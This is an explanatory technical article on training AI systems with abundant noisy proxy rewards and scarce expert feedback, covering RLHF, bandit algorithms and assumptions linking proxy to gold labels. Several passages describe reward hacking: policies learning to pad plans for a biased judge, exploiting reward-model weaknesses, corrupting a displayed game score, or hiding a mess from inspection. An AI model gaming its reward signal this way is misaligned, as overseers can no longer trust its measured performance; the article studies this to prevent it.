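# Learning from abundant noisy proxy rewards with scarce gold-standard feedback

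## Two kinds of feedback: plentiful but biased, accurate but scarce

Learning from abundant proxy rewards with scarce gold-standard feedback is a problem in machine learning and statistics in which a learner has to choose actions, or write answers, that do well on an accurate measure. That measure is expensive, so the learner mostly sees a cheaper substitute, such as users' clicks or an automatic judge's scores. The substitute's errors do not all cancel out. Researchers want to know how to combine the two signals and what they can prove about the result.

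For example, a laboratory might train a language model to write research plans of about a thousand words, each for a given research goal. The training algorithm needs a score for each plan so it can make high-scoring plans more likely. A panel of experts can read a few hundred plans before the budget runs out, while an AI judge, a second language model with grading instructions, can score a million.

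The experts' grades are the *gold feedback*, the accurate but costly signal that defines success in the problem. The judge's scores are the *proxy feedback*. The model that writes the plans is the *policy*, a term for any rule for choosing actions or writing answers. The *gap* for a plan is the difference between the average score the judge would give it and the average grade the experts would give it. A plan with both a score and a grade is a *paired item*.

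Real projects look much like this. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the best first experiment for a proposal in alignment research. Training directly on expert grades used on the order of 100,000 of them. This was feasible only because the "expert" was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger language model standing in for human readers. At twenty minutes per plan, people would have needed about 33,000 hours.

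*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used no expert feedback during training. A frozen copy of the original model graded each research plan against ten requirements that another model had extracted from a published paper, and the reward rose with the share of requirements met. Human experts then spent 225 hours on a final evaluation in machine learning, and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. So a proxy reward can improve a policy somewhat without gold feedback during training. But because the experts evaluated plans only after training, their grades could not be used to correct the grader during it.

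What counts as gold-standard feedback depends on the problem. Goel and colleagues point out that the ideal test of a research plan is to carry it out and look at the results, which is rarely feasible. Compared with that test, even an expert's opinion of the plan is a proxy.

### Bias and noise

*Noise* is the error that averages out over many labels, and *bias* is the error that remains. In a companion experiment on short stories, Ye and Benton found that independent gradings of the same story by Claude Opus 4.1 varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging sixteen gradings reduces that spread to little more than a point. If the grader also gave florid stories five points too many, their average scores would still be five points too high.

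Suppose the laboratory wants to know the average quality of its policy's plans, on a scale where single grades vary with standard deviation 1. The average of $n$ independent gold labels has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 expert grades give 0.1. A million judge scores with the same spread have a standard error of only 0.001. But suppose the judge overrates these plans by 0.15 on average. The total (root-mean-square) error is then

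$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.001^2},$$

which is 0.15 to within a few millionths. Another million scores would not improve it. Since $1/\sqrt{n}$ reaches 0.15 at about $n = 44$, the million scores are worth roughly 44 expert grades for this purpose.

A constant bias does less harm in training than in measurement, because training depends mostly on how plans rank against each other. A judge that adds 0.15 to every plan's score still ranks them correctly. A bias that differs between plans is more harmful because it can change their ranking. Suppose a padded plan is worth 0.50 and a concise one 0.55, and the judge adds 0.15 only to the padded plan. The padded plan then scores 0.65 and the concise one 0.55, so training pushes the policy toward padding.

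Goel and colleagues ran into this in early experiments, where plans grew much longer as training went on. They attributed this to the known tendency of AI judges to score longer outputs higher, and to their own rubric, since a longer plan is more likely to address more of the requirements. They then strictly limited the length of the finished plan. Length is easy to see and limit, but a judge that overrated, say, confident predictions of success would be much harder to catch without expert grades.

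One might hope that enough proxy data would expose its own bias. In general it does not. Suppose 60% of a system's answers get a "like". That fits a world in which 60% of the answers are good and every like is accurate. It fits equally well a world in which half the answers are good, users fail to like 10% of the good ones, and users like 30% of the bad ones ($0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$). *CleanRM* (2026), a method for learning from clicks and likes, starts from this obstacle: the error rates are generally unidentifiable from the noisy feedback alone, so the method assumes a small set of clean labels as well. (The errors go by the name of noise there, but the example shows that they can shift the average too, which makes them partly bias.)

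Medicine, education and law often have a few gold labels from experts, but even then it is often unclear whether adding proxy data helps a learner find a good policy. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* addresses this question, and the answer depends on how the proxy relates to the gold labels.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

In AI safety, the problem dates from 2016, when Paul Christiano described *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* in an informal essay. Amodei and colleagues discussed it the same year in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and sees a reward for everything it does. In the semi-supervised form, the agent sees its true reward on only a small share of episodes (complete runs of the task) but is still judged on its performance in all of them.

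Their example was a cleaning robot whose true reward is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours, which nobody will do after every cleaning. The robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of that inspection fairly well. Later it could learn that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is nearly as useful. The proposal was to build agents that find such proxies themselves and learn when each one is valid.

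Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode came with its reward. An agent can always discard the episodes without a reward and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this is usually very slow. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. They then proposed Atari games, where the agent gets a few direct reports of its reward and otherwise relies on the score shown on the screen. In one variant, the agent can corrupt this proxy by altering the displayed score without altering the real one.

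Besides saving labels, a hoped-for benefit is that the agent has a reason to keep its cheap signals informative, because it needs them to predict a sparse but reliable evaluation. Hiding a mess under the rug would stop the user's reaction from predicting the real reward, so the agent should avoid it. This argument depends on the evaluation being reliable, because the agent has no such reason if the detailed inspection never includes looking under the rug.

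### From human comparisons to a trained policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that agents can learn from sparse human judgments. People without special expertise compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior. Agents learned Atari games and simulated robot locomotion without access to the environments' own rewards, with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

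The method became *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), now a standard way to train language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out its usual steps. Developers begin with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a *reward model*, a model that predicts how good an answer is, to those comparisons. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the predicted reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

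$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

An answer whose reward is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is 2 higher has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every answer's reward doesn't change any prediction. A constant bias therefore doesn't affect comparisons and can't be detected from them.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to score highly on the reward model. It maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty of $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probability distribution has moved from the starting policy's. The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy that moves too far from its starting point may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of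 improving.

The reward model is thus a proxy, fitted to a limited number of human comparisons and then queried without limit. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* goes further by having an AI model, such as the grader of Goel and colleagues, supply the comparisons or scores. Human comparisons then become the scarce gold standard, even though they too are noisy and differ from person to person.

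### Arms, regret and upper confidence bounds

Much of the theory studies the *bandit problem*, which is simpler than a full training run. A learner chooses repeatedly among $K$ actions, called arms. Each arm has an unknown average reward, and the learner sees a reward only for the arm it plays. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat language-model training in a similar way, with each prompt as an independent bandit problem and the possible answers as its arms.

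Let $\mu_a$ be the average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ the average of the best arm, and $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ the shortfall of arm $a$. (Bandit papers usually call $\Delta_a$ the gap; it has nothing to do with the gap between proxy and gold.) If $m_a$ is the number of times the learner plays arm $a$ in $T$ rounds, its *regret* is

$$R_T = \sum_a \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[m_a],$$

the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. A learner that never explores may settle on a bad arm for good. A learner that plays a random arm in a fixed share of rounds never stops paying for it, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

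*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms handle this by giving each arm the benefit of the doubt. They compute the highest average reward the arm could plausibly have, given the data, and play the arm for which that number is largest. The idea goes back to Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins in 1985, as Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, recount. The best-known version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. For rewards between 0 and 1, it plays each arm once and then, in round $t$, plays the arm with the largest index

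$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{m_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $m_a$ the number of plays so far.

Suppose the arms are two templates for a research plan, A and B, and the reward is an expert's grade:

| Round | Index of A | Index of B | Played | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | A | 0.7 |
| 2 | | | B | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.70 + 1.48 = 2.18 | 0.50 + 1.48 = 1.98 | A | 0.4 |
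| 4 | 0.55 + 1.18 = 1.73 | 0.50 + 1.67 = 2.17 | B | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.55 + 1.27 = 1.82 | 0.65 + 1.27 = 1.92 | B | 0.6 |

In round 4, template A has the better average, 0.55 against 0.50, but B has been graded only once. B's larger bonus gets it another try, which changes the ranking. The bonuses here are so large that the indices exceed 1, the highest possible grade, so they mostly reflect which arm has had fewer tries. By round 10,000, an arm tried 1,000 times has a bonus of about 0.14.

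The proof that UCB1 works bounds how often it plays each inferior arm $a$. It plays $a$ only if at least one of three things is true: the best arm's average is below its true value by more than its bonus, arm $a$'s average is above its true value by more than its bonus, or arm $a$'s bonus is larger than half its shortfall $\Delta_a$. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, each of the first two has probability at most $t^{-4}$ at any given numbers of plays, and these probabilities add up to a small constant over all rounds. The third stops being true once arm $a$ has been played $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ times. So UCB1 plays arm $a$ at most about that many times, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

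No sensible algorithm can beat logarithmic growth. Lai and Robbins proved that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem in a given class, then for large $T$ it must satisfy

$$R_T \gtrsim \ln T \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{KL}(a,*)},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(a,*)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm $a$ and those of the best arm. The reason is that the learner has to rule out the possibility that arm $a$ is really the best one, and this takes more samples the more alike the two arms' rewards look. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\Delta_a^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the inferior arm needs about $2\sigma^2 \ln T/\Delta_a^2$ plays.

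With a shortfall of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, that comes to about 460 plays of the inferior template, while UCB1's guarantee allows up to about 7,400. Ren and Zhang show that the difference lies in the constants of the analysis: for normally distributed rewards, a UCB rule with a well-chosen bonus has a regret guarantee whose leading term matches the lower bound.

All this assumes that the learner receives the gold reward in every round, which here means 10,000 expert grades, far more than the laboratory can buy. Running UCB1 on the judge's scores instead could make it settle on the worse option. Suppose A is worth 0.60 and B is worth 0.50, but the judge overrates only B, by 0.15. B's scores will then average 0.65, so the algorithm will eventually choose B in nearly every round and lose about 0.1 each time. Its regret then grows in proportion to $T$, and the logarithmic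 guarantee holds only for regret measured by the judge's scores.

### How versions of the problem differ

A laboratory that wants to use both expert grades and judge scores has to know whether they cover the same plans. Suppose grades and scores both have standard deviation 1 and a *correlation* $\rho$ of 0.8, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely the two move together across paired items. The difference between grade and score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.63. With 100 paired plans, the laboratory can estimate the judge's average bias with a standard error of 0.063. If the experts grade 100 plans and the judge scores a million others, the standard error rises to 0.1, because chance variation in which plans the experts read no longer cancels when grades and scores are compared. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for correcting predictions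 with a few gold labels, depends on having both a grade and a score for the same plans.

Who chooses the items for gold labeling also matters. If experts grade a random sample of plans, their grades are representative of all plans. A learner that picks the plans can request grades where the judge is least trustworthy, but those grades are no longer representative, and a correction that ignores this will be wrong. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an extreme case in which the agent sees a reward only if it accepts a penalty $c$. The paper found that the exact value of observing a reward is intractable to compute even in bandit problems, so it uses heuristics. Other learners, such as the research agents in *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), have no such choice. They see proxy scores while they work and get the gold evaluation only after they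 submit their final result, too late to change course within that project.

The problem is hardest when the policy changes while it learns. Suppose the judge overrates padded plans by 0.3 and scores all others correctly. If 10% of the policy's plans are padded, the average bias is 0.03, and a random sample of expert grades will make the judge look fine. Training on the judge's scores then rewards padding, and by the time 80% of plans are padded, the average bias is 0.24. The judge hasn't changed, and the old expert grades are still accurate for the plans they cover, but the policy now writes different plans. For this reason, Ye and Benton pause during training to collect fresh expert feedback.

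## What must be assumed about how proxy and gold are related

Proxy data alone can't reveal its own bias, as the example with likes showed, so it may not reveal the best action either. Suppose the laboratory has no expert grades, and the judge's scores average 0.60 for template A and 0.65 for template B. These averages are consistent with an accurate judge, in which case B is better by 0.05. They are also consistent with a judge that scores A correctly but overrates B by 0.15, in which case A is better by 0.10.

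Any rule that chooses a template from these scores alone therefore picks B with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. Its average loss is $0.10p$ if A is better and $0.05(1-p)$ if B is better. The worst-case average loss is smallest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 0.033 in either world, and more scores can't reduce it.

Expert grades help only if they cover the right items. A thousand grades for A would confirm that A is worth 0.60 and that the judge scores it correctly, but both worlds would remain possible because they differ only on B. To conclude that the judge is right about B too, the laboratory would have to assume that the judge's error is similar for the two templates.

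With enough gold labels for both templates, the laboratory could compare the templates directly and ignore the judge. Assumptions about the proxy matter because they can reduce the number of gold labels needed. Each assumption rules out some ways the proxy and gold labels could be related, and the guarantee it gives depends on which ones it rules out.

### A known bound on the gap

The simplest assumption is that the gap is never larger than some known number $b$. Writing $\mu_a$ for the gold average of action $a$ and $\tilde\mu_a$ for its proxy average, this means

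$$|\tilde\mu_a - \mu_a| \le b \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The action with the highest proxy average is then at most $2b$ worse than the best one, since the proxy can overrate the chosen action by at most $b$ and underrate the best one by at most $b$. For the same reason, an action whose proxy average is more than $2b$ below the highest can't be the best, and the learner can discard it without collecting gold labels.

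Here are four answers to the same prompt, with their gold values and the average scores of two judges:

| Answer | Gold | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Judge 1 is never off by more than 0.15. If the laboratory knows this, it can infer that S is worth at least 0.70, Q at most 0.60, and P at most 0.30. Only R could beat S, so the experts need to grade only those two. If the laboratory can't get even those two graded, it picks S and loses 0.10, well below the guaranteed maximum loss of 0.30.

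Judge 2 is off by as much as 0.40, which is too loose a bound to eliminate any of the answers. Yet Judge 2 puts the best answer first and Judge 1 doesn't. The bound limits how bad a choice can be, but it doesn't determine which judge will choose better.

Some bandit algorithms take $b$ as an input and use it to avoid gold trials of clearly inferior arms. But $b$ is hard to know, because it must bound the gap for every action, and a random sample of paired items estimates only the average gap. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.63 for the difference between grade and score, it takes 160 paired items to estimate a single action's gap with a standard error of 0.05. A laboratory could do this for two templates, but not for a language model, where every possible answer is an arm. A bound that holds for the policy's current answers may also fail for the answers it writes later in training.

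### Correlation on paired items

A laboratory can also allow the bias to be of any size and assume only that proxy and gold values move together. Writing $G$ for the grade of a random item and $S$ for its proxy score, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G, S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(G)\,\mathrm{Var}(S)}}.$$

If paired items are a random sample and proxy scores are plentiful, the laboratory can use the scores as a control variate, a correlated quantity whose mean is well estimated. The variance of the estimated gold average can then fall to about $1-\rho^2$ times what the grades alone would give, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and grades. With $\rho = 0.8$ that is 0.36, so 100 grades give about the same precision as 278 grades without the scores. The correction uses the paired items to remove any constant bias, so it makes no difference whether the judge overrates every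 plan by 0.15 or by 0.5.

This assumption is the easiest to check, because the paired items used to correct the bias can also be used to estimate $\rho$. If the correlation is zero, the laboratory has lost little more than what it spent on the scores.

However, the guarantee concerns an average, and a proxy that correlates highly with gold can still fail to rank the best answer first. Across the four answers in the table, Judge 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with gold but puts S above R. Judge 2 has a correlation of only 0.07 but ranks the best answer first. Much of Judge 1's correlation comes from giving P a low score. Without P it falls to 0.88, and between R and S alone it is −1. A policy that already writes only good answers needs a judge that can tell those answers apart, and a high correlation on a mixture of good and bad answers is weak evidence that a judge can do so.

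A similar problem arises with averages. Suppose the judge can tell that template A's plans are generally better than template B's, but can't tell a good A plan from a bad one. The correlation between its scores and the gold scores may be high across all plans, but it is zero within A, so the judge's scores don't make the estimate of A's average any more precise.

### Known flip rates

When feedback is binary, such as good or bad, researchers often assume that the proxy flips the gold label at fixed rates. Let $e_1$ be the probability that a good answer gets a bad proxy label, and $e_0$ the probability that a bad answer gets a good one. The important part of the assumption is that these rates are the same for every item with the same gold label. If a share $q$ of answers is truly good, the share with a good proxy label is

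$$e_0 + (1 - e_0 - e_1)\,q,$$

which the learner can solve for $q$ as long as $e_0 + e_1$ isn't exactly 1. In the second world of the earlier example with likes, $e_0 = 0.3$ and $e_1 = 0.1$, so a 60% share of likes gives $q = (0.6 - 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5$.

If the learner knows the rates exactly, the estimate converges to the gold value as proxy labels accumulate, with no further gold labels. This is a much stronger guarantee than correlation gives.

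In practice the learner has to estimate the rates from gold labels. Suppose the laboratory has gold labels for 100 of these answers, 50 good and 50 bad. The estimates of $e_0$ and $e_1$ then have standard errors of about 0.065 and 0.042, which give $q$ a standard error of about 0.065. Counting the good answers among 100 randomly chosen gold labels gives $q$ a smaller standard error, 0.05. Estimating the flip rates becomes worthwhile when the laboratory can reuse them many times, for example to compare fifty templates or to correct the loss on every example in a training run.

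That reuse is also where the assumption can fail. If users like 20% of bad concise answers and 50% of bad padded ones, a single rate $e_0$ will be too high for concise answers and too low for padded ones, so the corrected labels will still favor padding. The laboratory can check for this by estimating the rates separately for long and short answers, but it can only check features that it has thought of and has enough gold labels to test.

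### Errors confined to a small share of cases

Another common assumption is that the proxy is wrong on only a small share of prompts. Suppose gold rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the proxy ranks the best answer first on all but a share $\alpha$ of prompts. A policy that always gives the proxy's top-ranked answer is then optimal except on that share, where it loses at most 1 per prompt, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

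For this to work, the errors must be confined to a small share of prompts, not just to a small share of the answers to each prompt. If the judge greatly overrates 1% of the answers to every prompt, 100 random answers will include at least one of these 63% of the time, and the answer the judge scores highest may then be wrong for most prompts.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, gives a pair of bounds on how many observations it would take to learn the right behavior on the bad prompts. Each round presents a random prompt, which belongs to a "hard" set with probability $\alpha$, and the learner may ask for a comparison of two answers. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which answer is better on the hard prompts. In the proof's version, a comparison on a hard prompt favors a given answer with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and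 $\frac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. On all other prompts, the comparison is a fair coin flip. Let $\gamma$ be the average reward lost by following the policy that is right for the other world.

The lower bound is a *two-point argument*, which shows that a learner can't do well in both worlds until it has enough data to tell them apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two worlds' labels measures how much one comparison on a hard prompt helps, and it equals

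$$\kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

Comparisons on other prompts contribute nothing. After $t$ rounds the learner has seen about $\alpha t$ hard prompts, so the total divergence is at most $\alpha t\,\kappa(\varepsilon)$. By a standard inequality, any test between two equally likely worlds is wrong with probability at least $\frac14$ of $e$ to the minus this total. Each mistake costs $\gamma$, so in at least one of the worlds the learner's expected loss is at least

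$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-\alpha t\,\kappa(\varepsilon)}.$$

For the upper bound, Gaikwad adds an oracle that flags hard prompts. The learner waits for a flagged prompt, asks for a comparison and repeats this $m$ times, then chooses between the worlds by majority. The majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. To bring the expected loss down to $\eta$, the learner needs $m = \ln(\gamma/\eta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ flagged prompts. Since only a share $\alpha$ of prompts is hard, it has to draw about

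$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

prompts in total. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a target loss of $\gamma/10$, this comes to about 2,300 prompts, while the lower bound requires at least 226.

Both of Gaikwad's bounds grow as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, so they don't prove that the oracle helps, although Gaikwad presents it as the extra structure that overcomes the lower bound. The lower bound also applies to a learner with the oracle, because the oracle's flags are the same in both worlds and so don't help distinguish the worlds. A learner that knows the two candidate worlds doesn't need an oracle to find the hard prompts, because they are the ones on which the worlds differ. To prove that the flags help, a lower bound would have to cover many possible hard sets, so that the learner had to find the right one.

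The flags may still save labels. Both bounds count prompts drawn, but the learner with the oracle asks for comparisons only on flagged prompts, which is about 115 comparisons in the example. A naive learner would label every prompt and take the majority. Because 95% of its labels are coin flips, its margin is $\alpha\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and the same calculation gives about 46,000 labels. This is a comparison with only one naive method, and a cleverer learner might find the hard prompts without an oracle.

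A real flag would also make mistakes. Gaikwad suggests training two preference models on separate data and flagging the prompts on which they disagree, or training a classifier to predict where a model goes wrong on a small audited set. Suppose such a flag catches 80% of hard prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Because hard prompts are rare, more than half of the flagged prompts are false alarms, and the majority test needs about 550 labels instead of 115. The paper's result for imperfect flags counts only the correctly flagged prompts, so it leaves out this increase in labels.

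The paper's definitions also have a problem. As written, the comparison favors *the truly better answer* with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\frac12-\varepsilon$ in the other, but the better answer also switches between the worlds. Suppose answer 1 is better in the first world, where the labels favor it with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$. In the second world, answer 2 is better and the labels favor it with probability $\frac12-\varepsilon$, so they again favor answer 1 with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and no number of them can help, with or without the oracle.

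The proof needs labels that differ between the worlds. The natural repair is to have the labels slightly favor whichever answer is better in each world. The labels would then be noisy but not misleading, so the bounds would describe how hard it is to average out noise on rare prompts. Neither version of the proof includes gold feedback, so neither can be used to work out how many gold labels the laboratory should buy.

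Stronger assumptions give a more direct result. If every prompt the judge gets wrong is flagged, and the experts are accurate, then the experts only need to grade answers to the flagged prompts. With 5% of 10,000 prompts flagged, that's 500 prompts.

### Similarity between the proxy-optimal and gold-optimal policies

A proxy may give the wrong answers and still show which cases need the same answer. Zhu and colleagues use this idea in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* They compare the policy that training would produce from unlimited gold comparisons with the one it would produce from unlimited proxy comparisons. Both policies maximize expected reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the same starting policy, and they differ because the rewards differ.

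In the paper's example, an experienced doctor supplies a few gold labels and student doctors supply many proxy labels. Two patients in their twenties have recurring morning headaches. The experienced doctor knows that this can be a sign of something serious and orders a blood test for both. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers for both. A model trained on the pooled data would learn to prescribe painkillers, because the students supply most of the labels. But the student grouped the two patients together, as the experienced doctor did, so a few labels from the experienced doctor could correct the prescription for the whole group.

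The December 2024 preprint gives four conditions under which this works in general.

The condition of *shared level sets* requires that the gold-optimal policy give two prompts the same distribution of answers if and only if the proxy-optimal policy does. The student may be wrong about morning headaches, but has to be wrong about all of them in the same way. If a third patient has headaches only in the evening and both doctors would prescribe painkillers, the condition fails, because the student now gives all three patients the same answer and the experienced doctor doesn't. It also fails if the proxy separates patients whom the expert would treat alike, for example because it reacts to their spelling. Zhu and colleagues wouldn't expect the condition to hold for crowd workers without medical training.

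*Image inclusion* requires that every distribution of answers the gold-optimal policy gives to some prompt also be one the proxy-optimal policy gives to some prompt, possibly a different one. A student who never orders a blood test would violate this, and a simple preference for length can too. Suppose each prompt has one padded and one concise answer, and the gold-optimal policy gives the padded one between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on the prompt. If the judge's bias multiplies the odds of padding by four, the proxy-optimal policy gives the padded answer between 50% and 86% of the time, so it never matches the gold-optimal rates below 50%. The laboratory could easily correct this by dividing the odds by four, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it excludes some proxies that would be useful.

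The *finite-dimensional encoding* condition requires that a small number $D$ of coordinates can describe every answer distribution the two policies produce. Small changes in the coordinates must correspond to small changes in the distribution, and vice versa. This is a strong restriction because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The condition is more plausible for a narrow task, such as medical advice, than for general question answering.

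The last condition is *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how much the gold-optimal policy can change between prompts that the proxy-optimal policy treats almost alike. For some constant $L$ and some measure of distance $d$ between distributions,

$$d\big(\pi_{\text{gold}}(x_1), \pi_{\text{gold}}(x_2)\big) \le L\, d\big(\pi_{\text{proxy}}(x_1), \pi_{\text{proxy}}(x_2)\big).$$

A student doctor can meet this condition even if their doses are slightly off, as long as the doses change from patient to patient roughly as the expert's do. A student who gives nearly the same advice for a harmless headache and a dangerous one does not meet it unless $L$ is very large. For language models, this condition is probably more restrictive than the rule about shared level sets. Two different prompts rarely produce exactly the same distribution of answers, so the policies can satisfy that rule without having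 much in common.

The later conference poster for *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* lists only three conditions, replacing shared level sets with the Lipschitz inequality. This requirement is weaker because it allows the proxy to distinguish prompts that gold does not. In the poster's worked example, the proxy-optimal policy ranks three possible answers in the same order as the gold-optimal policy, but with less confidence. The example meets the conditions, but the error is very mild. If the goal were only to find the best answer, the proxy's top-ranked answer would be enough, and no gold labels would be needed.

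Under the four conditions, Zhu and colleagues prove that both policies can share most of their parts. An encoder turns the prompt into a point with $D$ coordinates, and a decoder turns that point into a distribution of answers. The gold-optimal policy needs only one extra part, an *adapter* that moves the point before decoding. The learner can therefore fit the encoder and decoder to plentiful proxy comparisons, freeze them, and use the scarce gold comparisons to fit only the adapter.

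The benefit is in the number of gold comparisons. For the loss measured on those comparisons to be within $\delta$ of its true value, whichever adapter the learner chooses, it is enough to have roughly

$$n \approx \frac{D}{\delta^2}\left(\frac{C\sqrt{D}}{\delta}\right)^{D}\log\frac{C\sqrt{D}}{\delta},$$

up to a constant factor, where $C$ depends on how sharply the decoder and adapter can change. Without proxy data, the formula is similar but has $D'$ in place of $D$, where $D'$ is the dimension of a general-purpose representation of prompts. Since the dimension is in the exponent and $D'$ may be in the hundreds or thousands, the reduction is enormous.

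However, the proofs show only that these numbers of comparisons are sufficient, not that a learner without proxy data needs the larger number. The smaller number is also too large to be practical. Even if $D$ is 2, $\delta$ is 0.1 and every factor in $C$ except its leading 96 equals 1, the formula gives about 2.7 billion gold comparisons. The result also assumes that the learner has already recovered the encoder and decoder exactly from the proxy data, but even a very large proxy dataset only allows approximate recovery. The preprint has no experiments, so it doesn't show how many gold labels the method needs in practice.

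A laboratory can't verify most of these conditions in advance, because three of them involve the gold-optimal policy, which it is trying to learn. It can look for violations, for example by finding pairs of prompts that the proxy-trained policy answers almost identically and asking experts whether the answers should differ. A clear case where they should would be evidence against shared level sets or a small $L$, but finding none wouldn't prove the conditions hold everywhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the conditions to guide data collection. In medicine, that would mean hiring medical students, who have learned which symptoms matter, before hiring a larger number of people who haven't.

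### Whether gold labels are accurate

All of this assumes that the gold labels are correct. Human preference labels, which usually serve as gold labels in language-model training, contain many errors and disagreements. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. For each pair, they counted how many of eight reward models that did well on the RewardBench benchmark preferred the answer the person had chosen.

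| Models agreeing with the human label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

Over 25% of the human labels had the support of fewer than half of the models. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the answer labeled better suggested asking the dog, while the other suggested a dog bed and toys.

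But the 25% isn't an error rate, because when a model and a person disagree, either could be wrong. Yeh and colleagues call the eight models "gold reward models", but the models are also proxies, trained on other preference data. Yeh and colleagues used several models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias, which doesn't help with a bias that the models share. If all eight score longer answers higher, for example, they will agree with one another and reject a correct label for a short answer.

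Close calls also produce disagreement without anyone making a mistake. If two answers are equally good and each of the eight models independently picks one at random, there is a 36% chance that three or fewer will agree with the human label, but only a 0.4% chance that none will. Close calls of this kind therefore make it harder to explain the 7% of labels that no model supports, which suggests that either those labels are wrong or the models share a bias.

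To find out which, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators relabel 160 items, 40 from each row of the table, and explain their choices. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The more models supported an original label, the more often the annotators agreed with it, which is some evidence that the models were detecting real errors. Among the items whose original label no model supported, the researchers examined those where most annotators rejected the label, and attributed 64% of them to plain mislabeling. That percentage is based on at most 40 cases.

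In other cases, there was often no single right answer. Many pairs in the harmlessness data contained two bad responses, and the original labelers had to pick one. The annotators disagreed with one another mainly because they had different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), used different criteria (29%) or were judging questions that depend on personal taste (28%). Better training would fix mislabeling, but labelers still wouldn't know the preferences of a user they know nothing about, such as whether that user would prefer shopping or the zoo.

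Yeh and colleagues also cleaned the dataset by reversing the labels that no model supported and removing the harmlessness items with low support. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the answers, so the test shows that the cleaned labels lead to answers that AI judges prefer. Showing that people prefer them too would require independent human judgments.

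The effect of these errors depends on whether they are noise or bias. If experts reverse 10% of comparisons at random, the margin in favor of the better answer shrinks to 80% of its size, and a learner needs about 1.6 times as many labels to detect it. Noise in the grades also makes the proxy look worse than it is. If a quarter of the variance in expert grades is noise, even a judge that scored the true quality of every plan exactly would correlate with the grades at only 0.87.

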